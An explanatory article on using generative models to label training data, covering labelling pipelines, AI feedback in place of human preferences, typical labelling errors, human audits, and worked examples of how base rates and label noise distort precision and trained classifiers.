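# Training Labels Made by Generative Models: Errors, Human Audits and Provenance Records

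## How a few human labels become a large training set

Supervised machine learning trains models on examples paired with answers, called *labels*. A label can be a class, such as whether a customer's message to a manufacturer reports a safety fault. It can also be a score from 1 to 7 for a summary, a preference for one of two chatbot answers, or a caption for a photograph. People used to write most labels by hand. Developers now often have people label a small sample and use a large generative model to label the rest. These models, such as GPT and Claude, produce text in response to written instructions.

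The *labelling model* assigns labels to unlabelled items, and the *trained model* later learns from those labels. Researchers who study distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, call the trained model the student. A *machine label* is any label that a model assigned, even if a person later reviewed it.

Human labels are scarce mainly because they take time and money. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 29 people at 14 US organisations, conducted between May and August 2024. Nineteen built generative AI systems and ten specialised in responsible AI. One developer who tested models for harmful behaviour said cybersecurity experts spent up to 45 minutes producing a single test example. Another worked in an organisation where dozens of teams evaluated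 models every week, which generated more output than human reviewers could score.

Spending more on human labels does not always improve them, because people disagree. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on moderating online abuse, reports that annotators reach only moderate agreement on statements that are toxic by implication, and that their ratings vary with their own psychological traits. Slang and coded insults also change faster than moderators can label them.

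### Weak supervision and pseudo-labelling

People were trying to avoid hand labelling before generative models existed. In *weak supervision*, they write rules that label items roughly. One rule might mark every message containing "smoke" as a safety report, and another might mark every message about an invoice as harmless. The rules conflict and make mistakes, so a statistical model estimates how reliable each one is from how the rules agree and disagree, then combines their labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely known system of this kind. In its user study, subject experts who wrote such rules built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and the models performed on average 45.5% better than models built from seven hours of hand labels. Models trained on large hand-labelled sets still performed better, by 3.6% on average.

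*Pseudo-labelling* starts from a small labelled set instead of rules. Developers train a first model on that set, use it to label the unlabelled items, keep the labels in which it has most confidence, and train again on the original and new labels together. A large generative model needs neither rules nor a labelled set, because it can label from a written description of the task, with a few examples or none. People instead write the description and check the results.

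### The pipeline step by step

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the early steps for social scientists. In its example, students state a study goal for the week in conversations, and the task is to score how specific each goal is.

The first step is to write guidelines. In this case, a goal as vague as "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, and a goal with no unexplained vague terms scores 2. The same text can instruct human annotators and, later, the labelling model. Similarly, the industry practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed most often obtained scores by giving a model annotation guidelines like those for human raters.

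People then label a small set of items. Developers treat these answers, called *reference labels*, as correct when checking other labels. Part of the set should become a *holdout set*, items with independent reference labels that are used only for testing, not for training or prompt design. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the labelled items to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose among the finished candidates, and 20–30% for one final test. These groups should be kept separate even though the labelling model is not trained on them. If a developer tries twenty prompts on the same items and keeps the one that scores best, its score is partly luck and will tend to fall on new items.

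Prompt design turns the guidelines into instructions for the model. The first prompt in the study-goal example did not explain what each score meant. On ten conversations, agreement between the model and the experts was 0.222 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model matched the experts on three conversations and scored the other seven one point too high. In its written reasoning for one of those seven, it described the goal as "measurable" and "actionable", which are different qualities from being specific. Revised prompts eventually raised alpha to 0.894.

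Those seven scores illustrate a *systematic error*, which recurs for the same kind of item and so does not average out. If the model's errors had been random, some scores would have been too low, and the average over many conversations might still have been about right.

For bulk labelling, a program then sends every remaining item to the model with the chosen prompt, usually with settings that limit random variation between runs. Developers can also force the output into a fixed format, such as a whole number from 0 to 2. This prevents answers like "two" or "7", but a label in the right format can still have no basis in the text. A *hallucinated label* is one that the item does not support or that is not in the permitted set. An example is "brake failure" on a message that only asks for a refund.

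Before training, a *checker*, which may be a person or another model, can accept or reject machine labels. In an *audit*, people check a sample of the labels to estimate or correct their errors. Practice was looser at the organisations Kapania and colleagues studied, where most checking was "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One practitioner looked through examples every few weeks, and another scrolled through a new dataset to see whether it made sense. A few ran small studies with experts such as doctors. One team sorted outputs by the labelling model's own confidence and treated anything above 90% as high quality, though the practitioner who described this saw that the logic was circular. The reliability of such a threshold depends on the model's *calibration*, the agreement between its stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the labels it gives 90% confidence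 should be right.

The interviewees knew that this was inadequate. Several blamed deadlines, and one said that attempts at better documentation had failed for the same reason. The sample was small and American, the interviewees worked mostly with text, and the interviews date from 2024, so they cannot show how common each habit is now. But they are a reason not to assume that a large set of machine labels has had a designed audit.

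Once the labels pass any checks, training proceeds as it would with human labels. The trained model may then label the next batch of data or help build the model that does. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes an example of this reuse.

 

In that experiment, a strong "gold-standard" model scored answers drawn from 100,000 data points. Smaller judge models learned from its scores and then supplied the training signal for further models. The researchers also used the gold-standard model for testing, to keep a single fixed standard throughout. Outside a controlled experiment, a chain like this is hard to reconstruct without a *provenance record*, which lists the person or model, prompt, version and review that produced each label.

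### Classifiers trained on machine labels

The usual reason to train a second model when the first can already do the task is to reduce running costs. Kath and colleagues explain that a large platform cannot afford to put every post through a big, slow model, so a small classifier handles most of the traffic.

Their survey describes an experiment by Horych and colleagues (2025) on bias in news text. Three generative models labelled each item independently, and the majority vote set the final label. This produced 48,330 labels, about ten times as many as existing expert-labelled datasets contained. Classifiers trained only on these labels performed nearly as well as classifiers trained on expert labels, and in some comparisons better. They also beat the labelling models themselves by 5–9% on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that remains informative when one class is rare, though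 this comparison slightly favours the classifiers because the labelling models worked without examples. A classifier can outperform the models that labelled its training data when their mistakes are scattered enough for voting and training to smooth them out, but voting does not correct a mistake that all three models share.

### AI feedback in place of human preferences

Machine labels also shape how chatbots behave. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each comparison is a label, and RLHF typically uses tens of thousands. A *reward model* learns to predict people's choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

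In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model make all the comparisons for harmlessness. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. For each pair of answers, a program drew a principle at random and gave the model the conversation, the principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. Each label consisted of the probabilities the model assigned to options A and B.

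Such a *soft label* carries more information than a simple choice because it distinguishes a close case (60/40) from a clear one (99/1). Soft labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing labels, which Bai and colleagues attributed to the soft labels being fairly well calibrated. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers then limited them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained model learned to give more extreme responses.

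The final dataset combined 135,296 human comparisons with 182,831 machine-labelled ones, which covered harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, people contributed the principles, some worked examples and 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335 prompts. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and a flaw in the wording of one principle could have affected thousands of labels.

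This dataset mixed the two kinds of label, so it did not show how well machine labels would work alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Their labelling model judged every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. The researchers averaged the two results, then trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels.

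Human evaluators preferred summaries from the chatbot trained on machine labels to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. They preferred summaries from the chatbot trained on human labels to the baseline's 73% of the time, and when they compared the two chatbots' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. In conversations meant to provoke harmful answers, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training on machine labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

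These results strongly support the method, but they measure the average quality of the finished chatbot, which a rare but serious kind of wrong label could barely change. The researchers also still needed 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons per task to find the prompt whose labels best matched human preferences.

AI feedback has since become common practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its spread from pairwise preferences to model evaluation and to rewards based on written rubrics, for tasks whose answers no program can verify. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The company says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can train future versions. Its announcement does not give the number of these rankings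 or the share that people review. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School that such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than for instructing the model directly, though he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. A statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality.

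### Counting right and wrong labels

For a label with two values, a *confusion matrix* sorts every item by what it truly is and by what the labelling model called it:

| | Labelled "fault" | Labelled "no fault" |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly a fault** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Truly no fault** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

*Sensitivity* is the share of messages reporting a fault that the model labels "fault", TP / (TP + FN). *Specificity* is the share of harmless messages that it does not label "fault", TN / (TN + FP). *Precision* is the share of messages labelled "fault" that do report one, TP / (TP + FP). The *base rate* is the share of all messages that report a fault.

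Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it also depends on how common faults are. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is misleading when a class is rare, as Fang and colleagues also warn. If 1% of messages report a fault, a model that labels every message "no fault" is 99% accurate but finds none of the faults.

Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 customer messages and wants to train a classifier to spot reports of safety faults. Only 1,000 of the messages report one, a base rate of 1%. The labelling model correctly labels 98% of these reports (its sensitivity) and 98% of the other messages (its specificity). The manufacturer's staff have time to check 1,000 messages. They don't know the base rate, sensitivity or specificity, and can learn about them only from the messages they choose to check.

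## Hallucinated labels and other errors of labelling models

At 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the manufacturer's labelling model mislabels 2,000 of the 100,000 messages. These errors can have different causes. A stricter output format would remove some and a better prompt would remove others, but some would remain after both changes.

### Labels outside the permitted set

The easiest errors to catch are labels that the developer never offered. A model told to choose between "fault" and "no fault" may answer "possible overheating". *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), a paper on finding personal data in web traffic, describes a program that checks every label against the permitted list. If a label is not on the list, the program turns it into an *embedding*, a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the permitted label with the most similar embedding. If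 the two are similar enough, the program substitutes the permitted label. Otherwise it discards the annotation or flags the item for another attempt.

Replacing an unlisted label with the nearest permitted category works for synonyms, but some unlisted labels refer to a different object. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) studied systems that pair a language model with an object detector to label photographs, and examined 771 labels from outside a standard list of 80 categories. When a label was another name for the object that human annotators had marked, or a more specific one, the system located the marked object 82–87% of the time. When the label named a different object, such as a helmet or a shelf, the figure was about 13%. The comparison is partly circular, because the study used the detected locations both to sort the labels and to score them, but sorting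 the labels by their wording alone left a similar gap. Replacing "helmet" with the nearest permitted category would prevent a program from detecting the error.

Some newer systems rule out unlisted labels by design. *Typed decision models*, such as TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each, though they can still give a wrong option the highest probability.

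### Labels that the item does not support

A model may choose a permitted label that has no basis in the item because it favours certain labels whatever it is shown. *Zero-MELO* (2026) reports an extreme case from the recognition of small gestures in video. One way to label a clip is to calculate the probability the model assigns to the wording of each permitted label, then take the most probable. With this method, the model MiMo-VL ranked "Buckle button, pulling shirt collar, adjusting tie" first for nearly every clip. Correcting the scores for such built-in preferences, using a blank input as the reference, raised another model's average accuracy across gesture classes from 3.3% to 17.7%. That is still poor, but the size of the gain suggests that the wording of the labels had been affecting the scores more than the video had.

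A common error in labelling text is to apply a label to an item that mentions the label's subject but doesn't meet its definition. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) used a model to label passages by the criteria people used to justify an evaluation. A researcher then read 60 randomly chosen passages for each label the model had assigned. One of the two recurring errors was to apply a label to passages that only debated whether a criterion was relevant or what it meant. In a smoke alarm manufacturer's data, a model could similarly label a customer's question about whether batteries are included as a battery problem.

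Negation can also cause labelling errors. The medical newsletter AI-Rx gives the example of a model that labels a radiology report as malignant when the report reads "No features of malignancy". The report contains the word "malignancy" but supports the opposite label.

### Invented evidence

Developers often ask the labelling model for a reason or a supporting quotation so that a reviewer can check the label quickly, but the model can get these wrong too. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had models compare short hotel advertisements with the full hotel descriptions, mark any errors and explain each one. GPT-4o marked 556 errors, often for nonsensical reasons. Two sets of human annotators marked 320 and 315 in the same material, and even those counts were too high. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, had the opposite fault of marking very few errors, though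 the ones it marked were real. Both models are now old, but these results are a reason not to treat an explanation as proof that a label is sound.

Quotations are easier to verify, because a program can search for them in the source. How often models invent them is disputed. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) responds to critics who had implied that all the quotations in a model's analysis were fabricated. In its test, a model produced 273 thematic labels, each with a quotation, and all 21 of the quotations that were checked appeared in the data. This shows that models don't always invent all their quotations, but the sample is too small to show that invention is rare. If 13% of the quotations were invented, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 21. A genuine quotation can also fail to support its label, as "No features of malignancy"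 does.

### Unstated conventions and prompt wording

Many wrong labels come from a gap between what a label's name ordinarily means and how the annotators used it. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) measured how much this gap matters for current models. They replaced the methods used in 24 research papers, most of which had trained a special classifier, with Jev. Jev received a question based on each paper's label definitions, without labelled examples. It matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, and on the median test set it reached 86% of the original score.

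Jev's results varied widely by task. It was 87% accurate at judging whether a chatbot had refused a request, against 80% for the original method. When it ranked 737 techniques used in cyberattacks, its first choice was right 44% of the time, against 77% for the original method. A developer therefore can't assume that a labelling model's general accuracy figure applies to a new task.

Jev scored below the original method on 34 test sets. For 18 of them, Šuppa and Kopčan attributed the shortfall mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name did not state. This count is approximate, because a language model drafted the diagnoses and one of the researchers checked them. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They applied the label to 150 test posts, and Jev applied it to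 only 85. Models from three other companies also fell short on every test set of this kind that the researchers tried, so switching vendors would probably not have helped.

When the researchers added sentences stating the conventions to the prompt, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points. Full sets of questions, which a search program had refined using 500 labelled examples, added 14.4 points. Either unstated conventions were a smaller part of the problem than the diagnoses suggest, or a sentence or two could not fully convey them.

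Changing a prompt can also have the opposite effect to the one intended. Schmidtová and colleagues tried to make their models mark fewer errors by asking them to be more lenient and showing them an example of a correct advertisement, but the models marked more. In the study-goal example, rewording the prompt worked as intended. People can't reliably predict such effects by reading a prompt.

### Forced choices on ambiguous items

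Some items have no single right label. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, asked ChatGPT whether the sentence "I beat him badly" contained violent content, allowing only yes or no as an answer. ChatGPT answered yes. The speaker might have been describing a fight or a game of chess, but ChatGPT could not express that uncertainty in the required format, and a model trained on the label would get no indication that the sentence was ambiguous.

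Liu suggests recording disagreement between human reviewers in the label. If four out of six reviewers call a sentence toxic, it is labelled 67% toxic. Labelling models can also record uncertainty. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract diagnoses and their uncertainty from X-ray reports, then tested how the labels affected image classifiers trained on them.

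Ambiguity also makes errors harder to count. In *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026), models assigned each line of a clinical note to a section, such as "assessment and plan". When the researchers sorted the labels that did not match the reference, they kept a separate category for those that were a valid reading of the line on its own. Counting these as errors would make a labelling model look worse than it is.

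### Scoring whether the text supports each label

Developers can estimate how many labels in a large dataset are unsupported by having a second model compare each label with its text, which researchers call scoring the *faithfulness* of the labels. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, tested this on 10,000 synthetic course reviews. A program first chose the labels for each review by drawing one to three aspects of a course, such as workload or exam fairness, from a list of 20 and choosing a sentiment for each. GPT-5-nano then wrote a review to match. A label was wrong if the review failed to express it.

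GPT-5.2, used as a strict checker, examined 501 labels in 250 of the reviews. It found the aspect in the text for 77% of the labels, but the right sentiment for only 42%. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, then scored all 10,000 reviews by the share of each review's labels whose sentiment the text supported. The average score was 0.58. About 37% of the reviews had a perfect score and 22% scored zero.

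These scores are also machine labels, so Aperstein and Apartsin compared the checker with people. They took real student reviews that people had already labelled, and made false versions of the labels by reversing a sentiment or adding an aspect that the review did not mention. The checker's verdicts were right for 78% of 2,482 labels. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce, here about 50%:

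kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56

Kappa is read like Krippendorff's alpha, and 0.56 is moderate agreement. Most of the checker's mistakes were rejections of correct labels. It rejected 89% of the reversed sentiments and 87% of the added aspects, but also 31% of the correct labels.

Three people then judged 610 labels in 300 of the synthetic reviews. They confirmed that the aspect was present 55% of the time in the lowest-scoring quarter and 79% of the time in the highest-scoring quarter, so the score is informative. But even in the top quarter, where reviews had an average score of 1.00, they could not find about a fifth of the aspects.

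With labels this noisy, a trained model might learn nothing except how common each label is. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among the reviews and trained the same model again. They used *F1*, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1, to measure how well the model detected aspects. It scored 0.276 with the real labels and 0.182 with the shuffled ones. Marking every aspect as present in every review would have scored 0.183. So the model learned something about the text from the original labels, though this control can't show that most of them were right.

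Finally, Aperstein and Apartsin used the scores to filter the training data, and tested the resulting models on real student feedback. Training on the better-scoring half gave a mean squared error of 0.356 for sentiment, against 0.411 for a random half. Training on all 10,000 reviews gave 0.351, so filtering halved the dataset with little change in error. Filtering did not affect how well the model detected which aspects a review discussed. Training on only the worst-scoring quarter raised the sentiment error to 0.710.

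### Self-preference

A labelling model may also judge text more favourably if it resembles the model's own output, a bias called *self-preference*. This matters most when the labels judge machine-written text, as they do in AI feedback. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 labelled hallucinations in image descriptions written by several models. It rated its own descriptions as less likely to contain hallucinations, and found more mischaracterisations in those by InternVL and LLaVA.

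That pattern fits self-preference, but it would also appear if Gemma 3 wrote more accurate descriptions. To separate the two explanations, researchers need reference labels for each model's output. Self-preference would then show up as Gemma 3 missing a larger share of the hallucinations in its own text than in other models' text.

Aperstein and Apartsin faced the same concern, because OpenAI made both the model that wrote their reviews and their main checkers. They repeated the comparison with human labels using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, and kappa was 0.62. They took this as evidence that the scores did not depend on a shared model family. But the reviews in that comparison were written by students, so it could not show whether OpenAI's checkers were lenient towards text from OpenAI's own model.

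In a more informative experiment, they had models from four companies write reviews from the same 150 prompts, and GPT-5.2 checked them all. It judged the sentiment correct for 76% of the labels in GPT-5-nano's reviews, compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. If GPT-5.2 was biased towards GPT-5-nano, which is also an OpenAI model, the effect was too small to put GPT-5-nano ahead.

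### Random and systematic errors

Most of the errors described so far are systematic. A model that overlooks negation will tend to mislabel negated sentences throughout the dataset, and a prompt that omits a convention will affect every item the convention covers. A model can also assign a particular label too often or too rarely. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few posts as abusive, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

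Random errors are easier to reduce than errors that models share. Suppose three models label every message, and each mislabels 10% of the messages, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two models mislabel the same message, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If all three models mislabel the same 10% of messages, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

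Systematic errors also concentrate in particular kinds of input. The manufacturer's 1,980 false fault reports could be spread across its whole product range, or they could all be messages from barbecue owners praising the smoky flavour. Accuracy would be 98% in both cases, but in the second the errors would form a consistent false pattern that the trained model could learn.

Random errors can still distort a total, because they cancel out only if there are about as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. This is usually not the case when one class is rare.

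### The base-rate problem

The manufacturer's labelling model errs at the same 2% rate on both kinds of message, but there are 99 times as many harmless messages as fault reports:

| | Labelled "fault" | Labelled "no fault" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly a fault** | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| **Truly no fault** | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 2,960 | 97,040 | 100,000 |

The model finds 980 of the 1,000 real reports, but it also marks 1,980 harmless messages as faults. Precision is 980 / 2,960, or 33%. Two out of three "fault" labels are wrong, although only 2% of all labels are wrong. The "no fault" labels are 99.98% right. Anyone who used the labels to count faults would get almost three times the true number.

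The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The first product is the share of all messages that are true positives, and the second is the share that are false positives. With sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 98%, precision changes with the base rate alone:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
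| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

This makes a balanced test set misleading. If the manufacturer tested the model on 500 fault reports and 500 harmless messages, it would measure a precision of 98%, but precision in the bulk run would be 33%.

For a rare class, specificity affects precision far more than sensitivity does. Raising sensitivity from 98% to 100% would recover the 20 missed reports but barely raise precision, to 34%. Raising specificity from 98% to 99.8% would cut false reports from 1,980 to 198 and raise precision to 83%.

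A checker's precision, the share of the labels it accepts that are right, also depends on how many of the labels it is given are right. In Aperstein and Apartsin's comparison with human labels, the checker's precision was 88%, and a little over half of all the labels in the test were right. If only 42% had been right, as GPT-5.2 estimated for the synthetic reviews, the checker's precision would have been about 81%.

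### How label errors distort tests for rare diseases

Hospitals and researchers also use machine labels to test other models. To measure how well an AI system detects a disease in scans, they can have a language model extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's report and use it as the reference label. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when some of those labels are wrong in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*.

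One simulation study used 10,000 artificial cases and varied how common the disease was and how often the labelling model erred. In one set of simulations, the system under test was perfect. When 10% of the cases had the disease and the labelling model had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, this system appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%.

The cause is again the false positives. The labelling model correctly marks all 1,000 diseased cases, but it also marks 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones. The system under test rightly calls those 900 healthy, and the test counts each of them as a missed disease. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 1,000 / 1,900, or 53%, which is exactly the labelling model's precision. (The paper's abstract pairs the 53% with a specificity of 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic both point to 90%. At 95%, the figure would be 69%.)

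When 30% of the cases had the disease, the perfect system's measured sensitivity never fell below 79%. When 90% had it, the measured specificity was too low instead, falling to 53% if the labelling model missed 10% of the diseased cases.

Chavoshi and colleagues also tested a more realistic system, with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. When 10% of cases had the disease and the labelling model's specificity was below 95%, the system's measured sensitivity was too low in all 5,000 simulated trials. Running more trials or adding more cases would not have corrected this, because the labelling model's false positives lowered every result.

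These simulations use assumed error rates, so they can't show how often real hospital evaluations go wrong. They also assume that the labelling model and the system under test make mistakes independently. If both make the same mistakes, the evaluation can overstate the system's performance instead of understating it. Suppose the manufacturer trained a classifier that reproduced the labelling model's output exactly, then tested it against the machine labels. The classifier would appear to have 100% sensitivity and 100% precision, while missing 20 real faults and raising 1,980 false alarms.

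## What a model inherits from machine labels

Most classifiers learn which label usually goes with each kind of item, so wrong training labels do lasting damage only if they change which label that is.

### Random errors

Take a group of customer messages that look alike to the manufacturer's classifier, and let q be the share of them that truly report a fault. If a missed fault and a false alarm cost the same, the best rule is to answer "fault" whenever q is above one half. Now suppose the labelling model gives each message the wrong label with probability e, whatever the message contains. The share of the group labelled "fault" is then:

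q′ = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

The first term counts real fault reports with the right label, and the second counts harmless messages with the wrong one. Rearranging gives:

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

When e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so q′ and q lie on the same side of one half. A classifier that learns q′ accurately will make the same decisions as one that learns q. If e is one half, the labels contain no information, and if e is above one half, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth.

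The manufacturer's labelling model mislabels 2% of fault reports and 2% of harmless messages, and two out of three of its "fault" labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the wrong "fault" labels are spread across all 99,000 harmless messages, so about 2% of questions about delivery times would be labelled "fault", compared with 98% of reports of melting plugs. With enough examples, a classifier trained on these labels could get both kinds of message right, even though most of the "fault" labels are wrong.

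Random errors increase the amount of data needed. They multiply the right label's lead by 1 − 2e, and the number of examples needed to detect a small lead is inversely proportional to the square of that lead. For messages where q is close to one half, the classifier therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. That is 1.09 times as many at a 2% error rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

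They also distort the classifier's probabilities. When q is zero, q′ is 2%, so the classifier learns to give even a plainly harmless message a 2% chance of reporting a fault. Missing a safety fault is usually far worse than raising a false alarm, so the manufacturer might ask staff to read every message with at least a 1% chance, but with this classifier they would have to read all 100,000. The equivalent threshold is 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 2.96%, which the manufacturer can calculate only if it knows e.

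### Systematic errors

The decision rule stays the same only if the labelling model is as likely to miss a real fault report as to mislabel a harmless message. Suppose it misses 30% of real fault reports, chosen at random, and never mislabels a harmless message. If a message has probability q of reporting a fault, its probability of being labelled as a fault report is q′ = 0.7q, which exceeds one half only when q is above about 71%. The classifier will therefore label messages with a 60% or 70% chance of reporting a fault as "no fault", however many examples it trains on.

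Errors that depend on the content of a message can do more damage. Suppose some messages praise a barbecue's smoky flavour, and the labelling model marks 60% of them as faults. None of them reports a fault, so q is zero, but q′ is 0.6. A classifier that learns these labels accurately will call every such message a fault, so it will be wrong more often than the labelling model was.

When labels for a kind of message are usually wrong, more data makes a model more likely to learn the wrong label. A simple classifier might give each kind of message the label that most of its training examples have. If each label is wrong with a probability of 40%, the majority label is right 75% of the time with 11 examples and 98% with 101. If the probability is 60%, the majority label is wrong 75% of the time with 11 examples and 98% with 101.

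Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this as a sum:

total error ≈ labelling error + learning error

The labelling error is the distance between the true probabilities of each label and the labelling model's probabilities. The learning error is the distance between the labelling model's probabilities and those the trained model has learned. Extra machine labels reduce only the learning error. Both errors compare probabilities rather than decisions, so symmetric random noise also counts as a permanent error, even though it leaves the best decisions unchanged.

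### Lower accuracy and unstable predictions

Lu and Smith tested how much machine labels reduce a model's performance. They used RoBERTa, a small relative of Google's language model BERT that developers use to classify text cheaply. For each of four datasets, they trained one version on human labels and others on labels from Qwen2.5, a generative model, in its 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes. Each labelling prompt included three examples. They repeated every training run five times and used at most 5,000 training items.

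The table compares human labels with those of the larger labelling model. F1 scores are multiplied by 100 and averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The last column gives the share of test items that received the same prediction in all five runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, human / machine labels | F1, human / machine labels | Same prediction in all runs, human / machine labels |
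|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% / 93.0% | 93.8 / 92.9 | 90.0% / 86.6% |
| Product categories | 96.3% / 92.7% | 96.2 / 92.9 | 95.2% / 69.4% |
| Party manifestos | 83.6% / 71.5% | 79.4 / 60.6 | 82.0% / 30.5% |
| Abusive tweets | 91.1% / 83.9% | 75.2 / 56.5 | 88.5% / 77.5% |

Machine labels barely reduced performance on film reviews, which are easy to classify and evenly split between positive and negative. On the manifestos and tweets, where some classes are rare, F1 fell by almost 19 points, far more than accuracy did. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did worst on the rare classes.

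Switching from the 3-billion-parameter to the 7-billion-parameter version of the labelling model raised the classifier's accuracy from 66% to 93% on product categories but lowered it from 87% to 84% on abusive tweets.

The instability matters to anyone whose case depends on a single prediction. On the manifestos, a classifier trained on machine labels gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than a third of the items. One likely cause is that labelling errors leave some kinds of item split almost evenly between two labels, so small differences between training runs can change which label the classifier predicts.

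As Lu and Smith added training data, performance also stopped improving earlier with machine labels than with human labels. Their formula predicts this if many of the labelling errors are systematic, because the labelling error remains once the learning error is small.

They then tried two ways of putting some human labels back into the training set. The first replaced the machine labels that the labelling model was least certain about. This raised F1 on the manifestos by only 2 points, and on abusive tweets the share of stable predictions fell from 77% to 56%. The second had the model label each item several times with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels wherever its answer changed. This closed between 57% and 84% of the gap in accuracy, depending on the dataset, and restored stability on the manifestos but not on the tweets. However, labelling everything several times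 reduces the saving, and this method would miss any mistake that the model makes every time.

Both labelling models date from 2024 and were small by that year's standards. Current models would probably make fewer errors on these datasets, but they can still misapply a convention that the prompt does not state.

### A classifier that outperformed its labelling models

The news-bias experiment that Kath and colleagues describe in their survey had a more encouraging result. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) studied sentences with biased wording, such as one that adds "shockingly" to a report about vaccine supplies. They tested 13 generative models on about 3,000 expert-labelled sentences and chose three inexpensive models that did well. For each new sentence, the prompt included up to eight similar sentences with human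 labels and explanations.

The researchers drew sentences from outlets across the political spectrum. After the three models had voted on the labels, the researchers discarded sentences until exactly half of those from each part of the spectrum were labeled "biased". They trained a RoBERTa classifier on about 34,000 of the remaining 48,330 sentences and, for comparison, trained another on the 3,000 expert labels.

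The researchers scored each system with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The first test used held-out sentences from the expert-labelled dataset, and the second used a separate dataset that neither classifier had seen:

| System | Expert-labelled dataset | Separate dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Best single labelling model | 0.614 | – |
| Vote of three labelling models | 0.639 | – |
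| Classifier trained on 34,000 machine labels | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| Classifier trained on 3,000 machine labels | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| Classifier trained on 3,000 expert labels | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The classifier trained on 34,000 machine labels outperformed even the labelling models' combined vote. Each labelling model had eight examples in its prompt in this test, so a lack of examples does not explain the result. Training probably averaged out some of the vote's random errors.

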